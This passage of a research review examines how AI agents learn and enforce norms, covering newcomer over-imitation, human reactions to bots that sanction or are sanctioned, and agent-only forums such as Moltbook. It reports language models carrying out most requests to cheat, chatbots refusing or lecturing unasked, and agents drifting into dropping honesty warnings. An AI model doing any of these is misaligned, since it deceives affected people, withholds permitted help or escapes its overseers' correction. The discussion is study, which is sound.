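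Some results don't look like rule learning. With a Qwen model in the Direct Edit module, the newcomer obeyed a norm to begin each message with the invented word "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but less than 2 per cent of the time when the required word was "zorbax". A person who understood one of these rules would have no trouble with the other.

These results bear on the dispute between Leibo's group and Hadfield's over whether ordinary pattern completion is enough for learning a new norm. The modules made a large difference, which supports Hadfield. But the most reliable module was also the closest to plain pattern completion, since it only makes a draft resemble the examples. Leibo and colleagues could say that the newcomer already had the ability and needed only a prompt about what agents do in this community. That may be right about copying, but it doesn't explain how the newcomer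 could learn which behaviour to copy.

### Copying the sonnet

To test this, the researchers gave the other agents habits that weren't norms. For example, the norm might require a smiley face in every message, while one agent also wrote entirely in lower case and another often used exclamation marks. A newcomer that had learned the norm would use the smiley face without copying the other habits.

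The newcomers also copied the irrelevant habits. Those that followed the norm better copied more of these habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm required a single symbol, but the module inferred that every message also needed a second symbol, the word "side", and the invented word "velmish". The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which give more weight to sanctions, reduced the copying somewhat but didn't stop it.

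Psychologists call this *over-imitation*, and children do it too. If an adult taps a box before opening it, many children will also tap it, and one explanation is that they think tapping is part of the proper way to open the box. Copying everything can be sensible for a newcomer. A guest at an unfamiliar religious service, for example, may stand whenever everyone else does. If a message with four odd features gets an answer, and including them has no downside, the sender has little reason to find out which one mattered.

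So the researchers made copying use up words the newcomer needed for its answer. They limited its messages to 200 words and told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. They also gave the other agents wordy habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps of reasoning. A sonnet has 14 lines, so a newcomer that copied this habit might use more than half its words before it began to answer the question. Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found that preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when doing so means giving up something material.

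The newcomers didn't become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B, both their accuracy on the questions and their rate of following the norm fell by more than half, whichever module they used. The fall was especially steep for the combinations that had copied most when copying had no penalty, which suggests they kept copying. But a 200-word limit might lower the scores of even a newcomer that copies nothing, so the size of the fall doesn't directly measure over-imitation.

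The researchers argue that the newcomers imitate behaviour without grasping which parts of it the group enforces. This explanation fits well with the models they tested. It is less certain for the strongest models, because GPT-5.6 Sol ignored the extra habit on six of eight norms in the simulated café. The comparison isn't clean, since that model had already mastered those eight norms and could see an X at the exact moment of each violation. Running the sonnet experiment with a frontier model as both newcomer and module would show whether over-imitation shrinks as models improve.

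### What the tests leave out

Both experiments make learning easier than it is in most communities. They keep the norm fixed, so the newcomer never has to notice a change, such as a word its group used last year becoming offensive. NormGym also asks the newcomer to state the norm at every step, whereas someone entering a real café must first realise that there is a rule to learn.

Sanctions are also much more dependable in the tests than in life. In the simulated café, every violation draws an X immediately and nothing else does. If the X came ten steps late, the newcomer would have to work out which of several earlier moves had caused it. People also let many violations pass. Suppose they object to only one in five. A newcomer that saw five agents use the left-hand door without any objection would still have little reason to conclude that the door was allowed, because the chance of seeing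 no objection even if the café forbade it would be

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

Real sanctions can also be mistaken. A regular may snap at someone because he has had a bad morning, and a newcomer shouldn't treat the outburst as evidence of a norm.

Neither experiment gives the newcomer a chance to sanction anyone. In the simulated café it can only move or wait, and in the debate it can only try to get in. Yet in Hadfield's account, norms depend on ordinary members to enforce them. A newcomer could score 100 per cent on both tests and never object to a violation, like the silent robot whose arrival made the café's queue collapse. The training exercise in which a model judged other agents' moves comes closest to testing enforcement, but it tests whether the model can recognise a violation, which is easier than deciding whether and how to respond.

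### A result that would show competence

A convincing test would separate what people do from what they punish. For example, the regulars at two cafés might all bend the queue to the left and hum while they wait. In the first café, they object to visitors who queue in a straight line but ignore those who don't hum. In the second, they object only to visitors who don't hum.

A newcomer that only imitates the regulars will bend the queue and hum in both cafés, while one that learns from sanctions will treat the cafés differently. The difference should become clear when humming or bending the queue has a drawback. The newcomer that learns from sanctions should also be able to learn how the cafés differ by watching visitors get sanctioned, before it has broken either rule itself. If another newcomer neither hums nor bends the queue, the one that has learned from sanctions should object only to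 the straight line in the first café and only to the silence in the second.

The regulars could then change what they punish but otherwise behave as before. A competent newcomer might take a while to adjust, as people do, but should eventually follow and enforce the new norm. It should also cope when the regulars miss some violations and occasionally object for no good reason.

The standard for success should be the average score of ordinary people given the same information, not the best human score for each norm. If a model matched that average on norms that could not have been in its training data, it would show normative competence in Hadfield's sense. Claude Opus 5's score of 55.3 per cent might already match the average person's on the simpler task of learning one fixed rule, but nobody can tell from the best human scores alone.

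## What happens when people and machines sanction each other

A robot that has learned a café's norms perfectly still depends on how the people there respond to it. They may not bother to correct it or defend it when someone cuts in front of it, and they may laugh when it tells them to go to the back of the line. Researchers have studied such reactions in *mixed groups*, in which humans and AI systems interact, though mostly in short games between strangers.

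### Offender, enforcer and victim

In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) paid people to play a sharing game. A helper receives money and either splits it equally with a beneficiary, who has none, or keeps it all. A punisher who sees the helper keep it all can give up a quarter of her own money to make him lose half of his. An onlooker then learns what the helper or the punisher did and decides how much of her own money to send that player. The money triples on the way, and the player may return some of it or none.

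The amount the onlooker sends measures her trust in the punisher. The trust a punisher gains by punishing is how much more of their money, in percentage points, onlookers send to punishers who punish than to those who don't. The researchers analysed the choices of 3,761 people. In some games, a bot played the helper, punisher or beneficiary.

| | All players human | With a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared with a bot beneficiary | 86% | 59% |
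| Punishers who punished a human for not sharing with a bot | 48% | 27% |
| Trust gained by punishing a human for not sharing with a bot | 21 points | 5 points |
| Punishers who punished a bot for not sharing | 48% | 42% |
| Trust gained by punishing a bot for not sharing | 21 points | 19 points |
| Trust gained by a bot that punished a human | 21 points | 19 points |

The differences in the last three rows are small enough to be chance, so they don't support the claim in Makovi and colleagues' discussion that people earn less trust by punishing bots. People treated a bot much as they treated a person when it broke the norm or enforced it, but cared much less when it was the victim. If the café's customers behaved the same way, they would tell off a robot that pushed in and approve when it objected to a queue-jumper, but would often keep quiet when a man stepped in front of it. This resembles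 the bundle that Leibo's group calls "sanctionability without suffrage", in which a machine has responsibilities but few rights.

People may have neglected bot victims partly because they gained little by defending them. They also thought about the choice differently. When all the players were human, 47 per cent of participants gave moral or other general principles as a reason for their decisions, compared with 21 per cent when the beneficiary was a bot.

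Makovi and colleagues also found that following a norm raised trust more among people who believed that others agreed with the norm. The researchers then told some onlookers that most people in an earlier study thought helpers should share. This raised the trust that bots gained by sharing with humans from 44 points to 55 in one experiment, and the trust that humans gained by sharing with bots from 37 points to 46 in another. But neither experiment reproduced the other's effect, so the results only modestly support the idea that a machine's standing depends on what people think their community accepts.

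### Punishing something that doesn't mind

The players who punished bots probably didn't think the bots would suffer. When Makovi and colleagues asked 299 people whether a bot in the game would feel a desire or need for money, the average agreement was about 26 out of 100, compared with 83 for a human player. But people tended to agree that the bot would behave as if it wanted money (65 out of 100).

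Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, found a similar tension. They asked 3,315 US residents to judge a harmful act in medicine or war. Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either alone or under supervision. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average wish to punish was 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done, rating their awareness at 0.54 on average, compared with 1.92 for the humans.

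Participants also rated what punishing a machine would achieve, on a scale from −2 to 2. They doubted that it would deliver retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75), but thought that machines could learn from their wrongdoing (0.55). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay a fine.

Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want to punish machines mainly to reform them. Their own data count against this, because people who thought machines could reform were no keener to punish them, while those who expected punishment to deter or to deliver retribution were somewhat keener. Another suggestion is that people punish machines to teach other humans what is wrong. This fits better with how sanctions work in a café, where other customers also learn from a rebuke, but the survey didn't test it. The survey also didn't require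 anyone to pay for the punishment they wanted, whereas in the sharing game 42 per cent of punishers gave up money to punish a bot.

### Twenty rounds with supposed machines

Punishment is also supposed to help people cooperate. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, tested whether it does so when people think their partners are machines. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds in groups of four, deciding each time how many tokens to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. A player who put in one token therefore got back

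$$\frac{1.6}{4} = 0.4$$

of a token, and so did each of the other three. She lost 0.6 by contributing, while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

Every player was human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. This let the researchers separate people's reluctance to cooperate with machines from their reactions to how machines behave. On average, people who thought they were playing with machines contributed about three fewer tokens per round.

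Players in some groups could pay to reward one another, in others to punish, and in others to do either. Rewards or punishments alone raised contributions, but people still contributed less when they thought their partners were machines. When players could use both, there was no longer a credible gap. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 tokens in the machines' favour to 2.3 against them, so a gap of two tokens remains possible. The gap may have narrowed partly because people contributed less to human groups. Compared with having only one tool, having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens among people who thought their partners were machines and lowered them by 1.0 among those who thought their partners were human, though that fall could be chance.

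Players rarely punished anyone, using about 4 per cent of their opportunities to punish supposed machines and 2 or 3 per cent of those to punish humans. But the possibility of punishment may have been enough to keep people contributing. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if to see how little they could get away with. They stopped doing this when their partners could also punish them. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested with new data.

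The gap also disappeared without rewards or punishments when the researchers told players that only one or two of their partners were machines. These players contributed no less than those who believed their group was entirely human. This comparison was exploratory too, but it matters because real mixed groups usually include other people. Players may hold back mainly when no other person stands to benefit. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found a similar pattern in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*. Their 1,198 participants returned a machine's favours much more readily when they knew that a human would receive its earnings.

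*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that people's usual reluctance to cooperate with machines disappeared when agents built on language models acted fairly, but not when the agents acted selfishly or altruistically.

### When the machine does the scolding

Suppose a member of the gardening forum asks the forum's AI agent to help him write a reply calling a beginner an idiot. Leibo and colleagues describe four mild ways a machine can sanction a person. The agent could explain that members correct one another without insults, chide him for being unkind, refuse to help, or give him a thumbs-down, which need not be public or permanent. It could also use such ratings to decide which members to learn from.

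Chatbots already challenge people's assumptions and lecture people who didn't ask for it. They also answer questions about absent people, such as politicians. Leibo and colleagues think that if enough people read these judgments, they will influence what the culture considers appropriate. A popular chatbot that calls a president's conduct appalling could influence millions of people, rather than the few who would hear a dinner guest say it.

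Leibo and colleagues suspect that some people already experience a simple refusal as a sanction, and there is some evidence for this. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had turned to chatbots for mental health support felt accused of something they hadn't done. They described refusals as insulting and said they felt watched. When one participant used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide, it began to steer the conversation away from religious practices important to the participant's well-being.

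People can also fail to see a refusal as disapproval. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that people may take an occasional refusal for caution but repeated refusals for incompetence, in which case they will learn nothing about their own conduct. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial help the least negative. How the chatbot responded explained about 22 per cent of the variation in people's views of what it ought to have done, while whether the user's intent was harmless explained only 0.04 per cent. If people had accepted refusals as judgments on their requests, intent should have mattered more.

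Chatbots may also enforce the wrong rules. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) describes research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get round a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd. A human enforcer can make the same mistake, but can also let someone off when the rule makes no sense.

To find out whether people resent a machine's sanction more than a person's, researchers need to keep the sanction the same and change only who delivers it. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) did this by varying whether the moderator reviewing reports of offensive posts was a bot, a human or unidentified. Participants' ratings of the process barely changed. For example, the average rating for consistency was 5.55 with a bot and 5.54 with a human or unidentified moderator. But these participants imagined reporting somebody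 else's post, and the onlookers who trusted bot punishers in the sharing game weren't the ones losing money. Both results suggest that bystanders accept enforcement by machines, but we can't infer from them whether the people punished do.

People may feel a rebuke from a machine less strongly than one from a person. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* cites a brain-imaging study in which unfair offers from humans activated a region associated with negative emotions more strongly than unfair offers from machines did. If rebukes work the same way, people may resent a machine's rebuke less but also find it easier to ignore.

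### Letting a machine break the rule

A machine can also weaken a norm when a person acts through it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for a one, two cents for a two, and so on. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it.

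- When they wrote a rule for each possible roll, about 75 per cent were honest.
- When they chose example data to train the machine, about 50 per cent were.
- When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were.

The last figure is based on a strict definition of cheating, which included setting the dial even one notch away from accuracy. But the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead.

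Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say "report a six when I roll a two". This can't be the whole explanation, because people who had to write that kind of rule still cheated more than those who reported for themselves.

It is less clear that people asked for cheating because the agent was a machine. A sales manager who tells her staff to hit their targets without asking how also uses vague instructions to avoid responsibility. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no credible difference between those for humans and those for machines. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people asked machines to cheat slightly more.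 On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent.

The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out about 60 per cent of them in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task. When a human assistant refuses to cheat, she also shows her boss that the request was out of line, a sanction that a boss avoids by using a compliant machine.

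The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective remedy was to end each request with a sentence that forbade the specific kind of cheating. General reminders about fairness worked less well. Developers would therefore have to foresee each kind of cheating, which is difficult when nobody has written the norms down.

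### Who may tell a machine to correct people

If machines are going to sanction people, someone has to decide which behavior they should sanction. Leibo and colleagues give two examples that are likely to provoke very different reactions. In one, an artificial teacher corrects disruptive children in its class. In the other, a government passes a law requiring every chatbot to rebuke impolite speech.

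The case for letting a machine teacher correct children is that correction is part of a teacher's job. One child's shouting can spoil a lesson for everyone else, and children have to learn how to behave from somebody. The machine's authority is also limited to one classroom, and parents know whom to complain to. Leibo and colleagues think children could learn this way, as long as the designer makes sure the machine corrects them in the right situations, and not too harshly or too often.

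The main danger is that the machine will misjudge some children. Leibo and colleagues cite research showing that both software and human moderators flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts. A machine teacher with the same bias would rebuke some children for the way their families talk. The school would need to set the rules itself, check whether some groups are rebuked more than others, and give children and parents an adult who can overrule the machine. The public body using the AI should answer for what the AI does, as Albania's Constitutional Court held about Diella.

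Leibo and colleagues find the politeness law fairly dystopian, but acknowledge that people in other societies might not. A supporter of the law could cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has argued that democratic governments may deliberately try to change norms, as they do with campaigns against smoking. The supporter could add that chatbots will correct people anyway, and that voters can remove a government but not the managers of an AI company.

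However, Sunstein thinks such campaigns are justified only if they leave nobody worse off, and the law would probably fail that condition. A single national standard of politeness would burden people whose friends use rude words affectionately and anyone with good reason to be angry.

The law would also remove a check on bad rules. People can let an unpopular norm lapse by ignoring violations, as drivers do with some speed limits. Chatbots required to rebuke all rude remarks would keep doing so after people had stopped minding them. A school's rule can outlive its purpose too, but it affects far fewer people, and the staff can change it.

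A government that went ahead would need much stronger safeguards than a school. It could publish the exact standard, have each chatbot disclose that the law requires the rebuke, and let people challenge the standard in court. An expiry date would force legislators to ask regularly whether people still wanted the standard. The government could also exempt private conversations, since a rude message that only a chatbot reads offends nobody else.

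### What a lasting group would have to show

Most of this evidence comes from brief encounters. The players in the sharing game dealt with strangers once, and the people in Köbis and colleagues' first experiment reported ten die rolls in a single session. The 20-round game lasted longer but included no machines, so nobody could learn whether punishing one changed its behaviour. Café regulars who see the same robot every morning would find out. If a month of complaints changed nothing, they might give up on the robot or complain to its owner.

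To study a lasting group, researchers could work with a forum whose members deal with the same AI agent for a year. When a member insults someone, the forum would send a rebuke with the same wording each time, but choose at random whether it comes from the agent or a human moderator. The researchers could compare how often members rebuked by the agent and members rebuked by a moderator offend again, appeal or leave. They could also record whether members keep correcting the agent and whether it improves when they do.

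They would also need to watch how members treat one another. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes experiments in which people treated unfairly by an algorithm were later less willing to punish an unfair human. No comparison group dealt with a fair algorithm, so contact with any machine might have had the same effect.

Even a fair agent could weaken a forum's norms if members left all the rebuking to it. Researchers could count how often members rebuke one another before the agent arrives and a year later, then switch the agent off for a month. If members started objecting to insults again, they would still be able to uphold the norm themselves, but if they stayed silent while insults increased, the norm would have come to depend on the agent and whoever runs it.

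## Whether machines-only groups keep norms of their own

If an AI agent does all the rebuking on a gardening forum, the human members can still switch it off and start objecting to insults themselves. In a *machines-only group*, AI agents deal with one another and no human takes part directly, so there are no human members to take over. These groups are getting easier to set up. For example, Google's Agent2Agent protocol, announced in 2025, lets AI agents coordinate directly. Agents that merely behave alike share at most a convention. To have a norm, they must also disapprove of agents that behave differently, regularly enough that the others expect it.

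### Copying, error and drift

Leibo and colleagues expect norms to evolve among machines that talk to one another in ordinary language. The machines would start with norms learned from people and pass them on with occasional mistakes. Some of the altered norms would spread faster than others, because what the machines consider appropriate affects how efficiently they communicate. Norms would change without any person or machine planning it.

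An invented example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose purchasing agents have learned from people to add "I have not checked this" when they pass on an unverified price. Through a copying error, 1 per cent of them lose the habit. Their messages are shorter, so they complete 10 per cent more exchanges than the others, and agents copy habits in proportion to how often they meet them. Each round of copying then multiplies the odds that an agent omits the warning by 1.1. After $n$ rounds the odds are

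$$\frac{1}{99}\times 1.1^{\,n},$$

which first exceeds 1 when $n$ is 49. If the agents copy one another once a day, most of them will have dropped the warning within seven weeks.

Leibo and colleagues see a safety risk if humans cannot sanction the machines, because the machines' norms could then drift away from human values. In the example, the warning would survive if people blocked more than one in eleven of the exchanges that lacked it, because agents that omitted it would then complete fewer exchanges than agents that included it.

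Norms could also drift through training data. Language models learn much of their moral common sense from text, and Leibo and colleagues expect most of the data on the internet to be at least partly AI-generated before long. New models would then learn what is appropriate largely from older models. People might also pick up machines' norms by reading what machines write or by being sanctioned by them.

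Leibo and colleagues suggest that machines might sanction one another by restricting access to data, computing power or networks. But an agent can do this only if it controls something the offender needs, whereas anyone in a café can sanction another customer by glaring at them.

Leibo and colleagues nevertheless think that separate machine societies are unlikely, at least on Earth, because human politics and institutions already exist here and new arrangements usually grow out of old ones. Companies will give AI systems many jobs for the sake of efficiency, but people may keep the job of governing those systems. Leibo and colleagues therefore think humans and machines will most likely share institutions. The exception they give is distant planets, where machines would have far more freedom to develop independently. They also warn that machines' dealings with one another will affect people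 as soon as those dealings have economic value, and wonder how humans would understand a labour dispute, or a war, between AI systems.

The argument about evolution depends on who does the selecting. If owners shut down agents whose manners they dislike, the surviving norms will suit the owners. The argument also assumes that agents copy one another, which researchers can check.

### Agreement without disapproval

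Language models can settle on a convention by themselves. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 to 200 agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents picked a name from the same list without seeing each other's choice. They gained points for a match and lost points for a mismatch. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and didn't know it belonged to a larger group. The groups still eventually agreed on a single name. Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference for them at the start.

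The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. When there were enough of them, the whole group switched. The number needed depended on the model and on the name the group had been using.

A simplified version of the game, with invented numbers, shows how a minority can change the name a group uses. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever of two names most of its last five partners used. If a quarter of the group always uses the new name, about 10 per cent of the ordinary agents will hear it from at least three of their last five partners and switch. A third of the group now uses the new name, so more agents hear it often enough to switch, and the old name soon disappears. If only a tenth of the group always uses the new name, about 1 per cent of the ordinary agents use it at any time, and the old name survives.

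No agent in the naming game disapproves of another. When two agents choose different names, both lose points under the rules of the game, whichever one departed from the usual name. So the game produces a convention without a norm, and anyone who can add enough agents can replace that convention. Sanctions might make this harder, but the added agents could use sanctions too.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025), language models played a repeated game in which each could contribute to a common pot. They could choose rules that let them sanction one another, by spending their own points to reward contributors or penalise agents that held back. Some models kept contributions high, while others wavered, contributed less and less, or followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series, which work through a problem before answering, had more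 trouble cooperating than some ordinary models.

Careful reasoning may lead a model to conclude that it does best when others bear the burden of punishing. The café's customers are also tempted to leave objecting to others when enough of them are willing to do it. The experiment shows that some machines will use a sanction that researchers give them, which is easier than working out for themselves what deserves one. Newer models have since replaced those used in both experiments.

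### Complaints on Moltbook

Researchers got a much larger group to study when Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It is a Reddit-like forum with thousands of communities where only AI agents are supposed to post. Many of the agents use OpenClaw, a free program that runs on the owner's computer and activates the agent at intervals to read, post and comment. Ning Li reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some seemed to have founded a religion, Crustafarianism, and others published manifestos against humanity.

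*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a month of activity by 148,000 agents. Of the 189 communities with enough posts to analyse, 130 had at least one recurring kind of post that looked like a local norm. But similar posts are weak evidence of a norm, because agents that run on the same language model may write alike without having read one another's posts.

Spam on Moltbook provided better evidence. In February, agents filled the site with lines of code that claimed units of a digital token under a protocol called mbc-20. On 9 February, these lines made up 96 per cent of all posts. Feng and colleagues examined 160 communities that had nothing to do with such tokens. The code reached 47 of them. Agents discussed the protocol in ordinary language in 30 of those 47, and at least one agent complained in 21 of the 30. One complained that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is the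 format of the code). Agents also discussed the protocol in 60 communities that the code had not reached, and complaints appeared in 30 of those.

Feng and colleagues take the last figure as a sign that agents enforce norms across community boundaries, as people do when they condemn something that happened to strangers. It is at least a sign that agents voice disapproval when nobody has wronged them. The difference between 21 in 30 and 30 in 60 could be due to chance, so it isn't clear that an invasion made complaints more likely.

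The complaints were also rare. Feng and colleagues counted 305, compared with about 600,000 token posts that month, or one complaint for nearly every 2,000 posts. The count leaves out complaints in comments and in communities about tokens, so the true rate was probably higher. Even so, a person who expected to be criticized so rarely for breaking a norm would have little reason to follow it.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, asked how agents respond when another agent gives instructions that could be risky to follow. They searched 39,026 posts for words such as "run", "must" and "how to", and found at least one in 18.4 per cent of the posts. They then searched the replies for warnings such as "unsafe" and "don't do this". Replies to posts with instructions were more likely to contain warnings than replies to other posts, and insults were rare in both groups.

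The word lists Manik and Wang use can't fully support their conclusion that the agents regulate one another selectively. A post explaining how to bake bread counts as a potentially risky instruction. A reply that agrees with a security tip and adds that weak passwords are risky counts as enforcement. Posts about security probably contain many instructions and also attract replies that mention risk, which could produce the same pattern even if no agent objected to anything. Manik and Wang call the difference significant but describe its size only as a higher proportion.

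Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments in *Form Without Function* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found no evidence that agents enforce community norms. Posts received 3.2 million upvotes but only 19,340 downvotes. The ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. A program that classifies how one message relates to another found disagreement in only 0.01 per cent of cases.

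These findings can be reconciled. The 305 complaints are about 0.03 per cent of the posts in Feng and colleagues' data, so a study of overall rates could easily miss them. A norm needs a pattern of disapproval that agents can expect to meet, and Moltbook's agents object too rarely to create one.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that only 3.3 per cent of the pairs of agents they examined had interacted in both directions, compared with 22 per cent or more on human networks. This counts against friendship on Moltbook more than against norms, which hold even among people who may never meet again. The agents' brief periods of activity are a bigger obstacle to norms. More than nine in ten of those that had posted or commented at least five times had become inactive by the end of the 40-day study, so most had little time to learn from a rebuke.

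### Whether anyone was listening

Neither Feng and colleagues nor Manik and Wang tested whether an agent behaved differently after a rebuke. The nearest test comes from Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, who studied votes. They divided each agent's posts into successive batches, for example of ten. Within each batch they picked out the 30 per cent with the highest scores and the 30 per cent with the lowest, then checked whether the next batch was closer in meaning to the popular posts or the unpopular ones. If $d$ is the distance in meaning between two sets of posts, the agent's progress is

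$$\big[d(\text{next},\text{low})-d(\text{now},\text{low})\big]-\big[d(\text{next},\text{high})-d(\text{now},\text{high})\big].$$

A positive number means the agent moved away from what did badly and towards what did well. The results clustered around zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, so votes had no visible effect on what agents wrote next.

The researchers also tested whether agents copy one another. They compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post, and found that its later posts were no more similar to that post than its earlier ones. This counts against the idea that norms were already evolving on Moltbook, because norms can't evolve unless agents pass them on. The token posts did spread very widely, but their purpose was to claim tokens, and owners who wanted tokens could have told their agents to post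 the code. The posts could therefore have spread without agents copying one another.

Feng and colleagues report that agents respond to approval. After their most popular post, 71 per cent of 9,214 agents wrote posts that matched their stated personas less closely than before. But the study also found that agents drift from their personas over time anyway. Repeating the comparison with a randomly chosen post would show how much of the change came from the upvotes.

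Li, Li and Zhou's test shows that agents didn't chase popularity, but not that they ignore rebukes. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, 99 per cent of posts received no downvotes, so a low score usually meant that other agents had ignored a post, not that they disapproved of it. The test also measures only the subject and wording of posts, and an agent could obey a rebuke, for example by no longer publishing passwords, without changing either very much.

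Many agents may never have seen the rebukes left in reply to their posts. Moltbook publishes a checklist that agents download and follow each time they wake. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for reading replies to their own posts, and 91.4 per cent of authors never commented in a thread they had started.

Owners can also deliberately set up an agent to ignore criticism. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes the rules for a cautious Moltbook agent called Sentinel. Under one rule, Sentinel must disengage if another agent challenges it or tries to get it to do something unusual. This is sensible protection against manipulation, because a hostile agent could disguise an attack as a rebuke, but a community of agents that all followed the rule couldn't correct one another.

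### Who was behind the agents

The agents paid far more attention to their instructions than to one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared old versions of Moltbook's instruction files and looked at what happened after each change. Four of the changes had these results:

| Change in 2026 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February: limits on what new agents may do in their first 24 hours | 32.9 actions per new agent on its first day | 4.0 |
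| 14 February: no cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community | 24,055 cryptocurrency posts there a day | 4,167 |
| 25 February: a puzzle to solve before a post appears, and looser rules on following other agents | 12,176 posts a day | 31,629 |
| About 1 March: a new checklist, with an instruction not to post merely because time has passed | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 |

Advice outside the checklist had much less effect. Moltbook had long encouraged agents to upvote helpful posts and correct mistaken ones, but they rarely did either. Even the checklist didn't always work. The March version made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the author took part stayed at about 13 per cent over the next four days.

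These changes don't show agents learning a norm. If Moltbook's server blocked a new agent's fourth post, the agent was prevented from posting rather than met with disapproval. The ban on cryptocurrency promotion also came as posting fell across the site, so the share of such posts in the largest community at first dropped only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. It had reached 15.1 per cent by late February, then jumped to 53.1 per cent after the changes of 25 February. If the agents had come to regard the posts as improper, they should have kept objecting. Moltbook's staff may have introduced the ban because agents had complained, in which case the agents' disapproval did have an effect, but only because people acted on it.

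People may have written some of the complaints. Ning Li recounts that security researchers found Moltbook's database unprotected and learned that about 17,000 human accounts were behind its claimed 1.5 million agents. Journalists found that anyone could post as any agent. Manik and Wang assume that agents wrote everything in their data, and Feng and colleagues' count of complaints doesn't separate agents acting alone from agents that people were prompting. There were only 305 complaints in a month, so a few dozen annoyed owners could have produced many of them.

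Ning Li tried to measure human involvement from the rhythm of each agent's posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while one that a person prompts at will should post less evenly. Li measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence. None of six widely reported phenomena, including Crustafarianism and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

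The 54.8 per cent may be too high. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook changed its recommended waking schedule on 5 February, during the two weeks that Li studied, from every four hours to every 30 minutes. Suppose an agent followed both schedules perfectly and posted every time it woke, for five days on each. It would have 30 intervals of four hours and 240 of half an hour. The average is 0.89 hours and the standard deviation 1.10 hours, so the coefficient is

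$$\frac{1.10}{0.89}\approx 1.24.$$

Li would count this agent as human-influenced, although no person had intervened. The autonomous share in Li's data also varied widely between periods. It was 9.2 per cent for 30 January to 2 February, 47.9 per cent for 3 to 6 February and 39.3 per cent for 7 to 10 February.

Scripts can also produce uneven timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents kept an irregular rhythm, but many of them left less than a minute between actions, far too fast for a person typing prompts. Li's best support comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to log their agent back in. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li infers that closely involved owners returned first. But Li also attributes a later rise in regular posting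 to scheduled agents resuming without manual help, which contradicts the claim that every owner had to log in.

The evidence that a few people had a great deal of influence is stronger. Li found that four accounts, which appear to have had a single operator, wrote 32 per cent of the comments collected in the first part of the study, almost all on one day. Zerhoudi and colleagues claim that Moltbook had no bot farms, because nearly every account on the social network X that they could link to an agent was linked to only one agent. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71 per cent of the linked accounts had a default picture and no description. In the simplified naming game, an operator with 32 per cent of the agents could have replaced the group's convention.

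An agent that no one prompts still follows a persona its owner wrote and a checklist from Moltbook's staff. People set Moltbook's rules and often took part through their agents, so it is closer to the hybrid society that Leibo and colleagues expect than to a society of machines.

### Acting together without objecting

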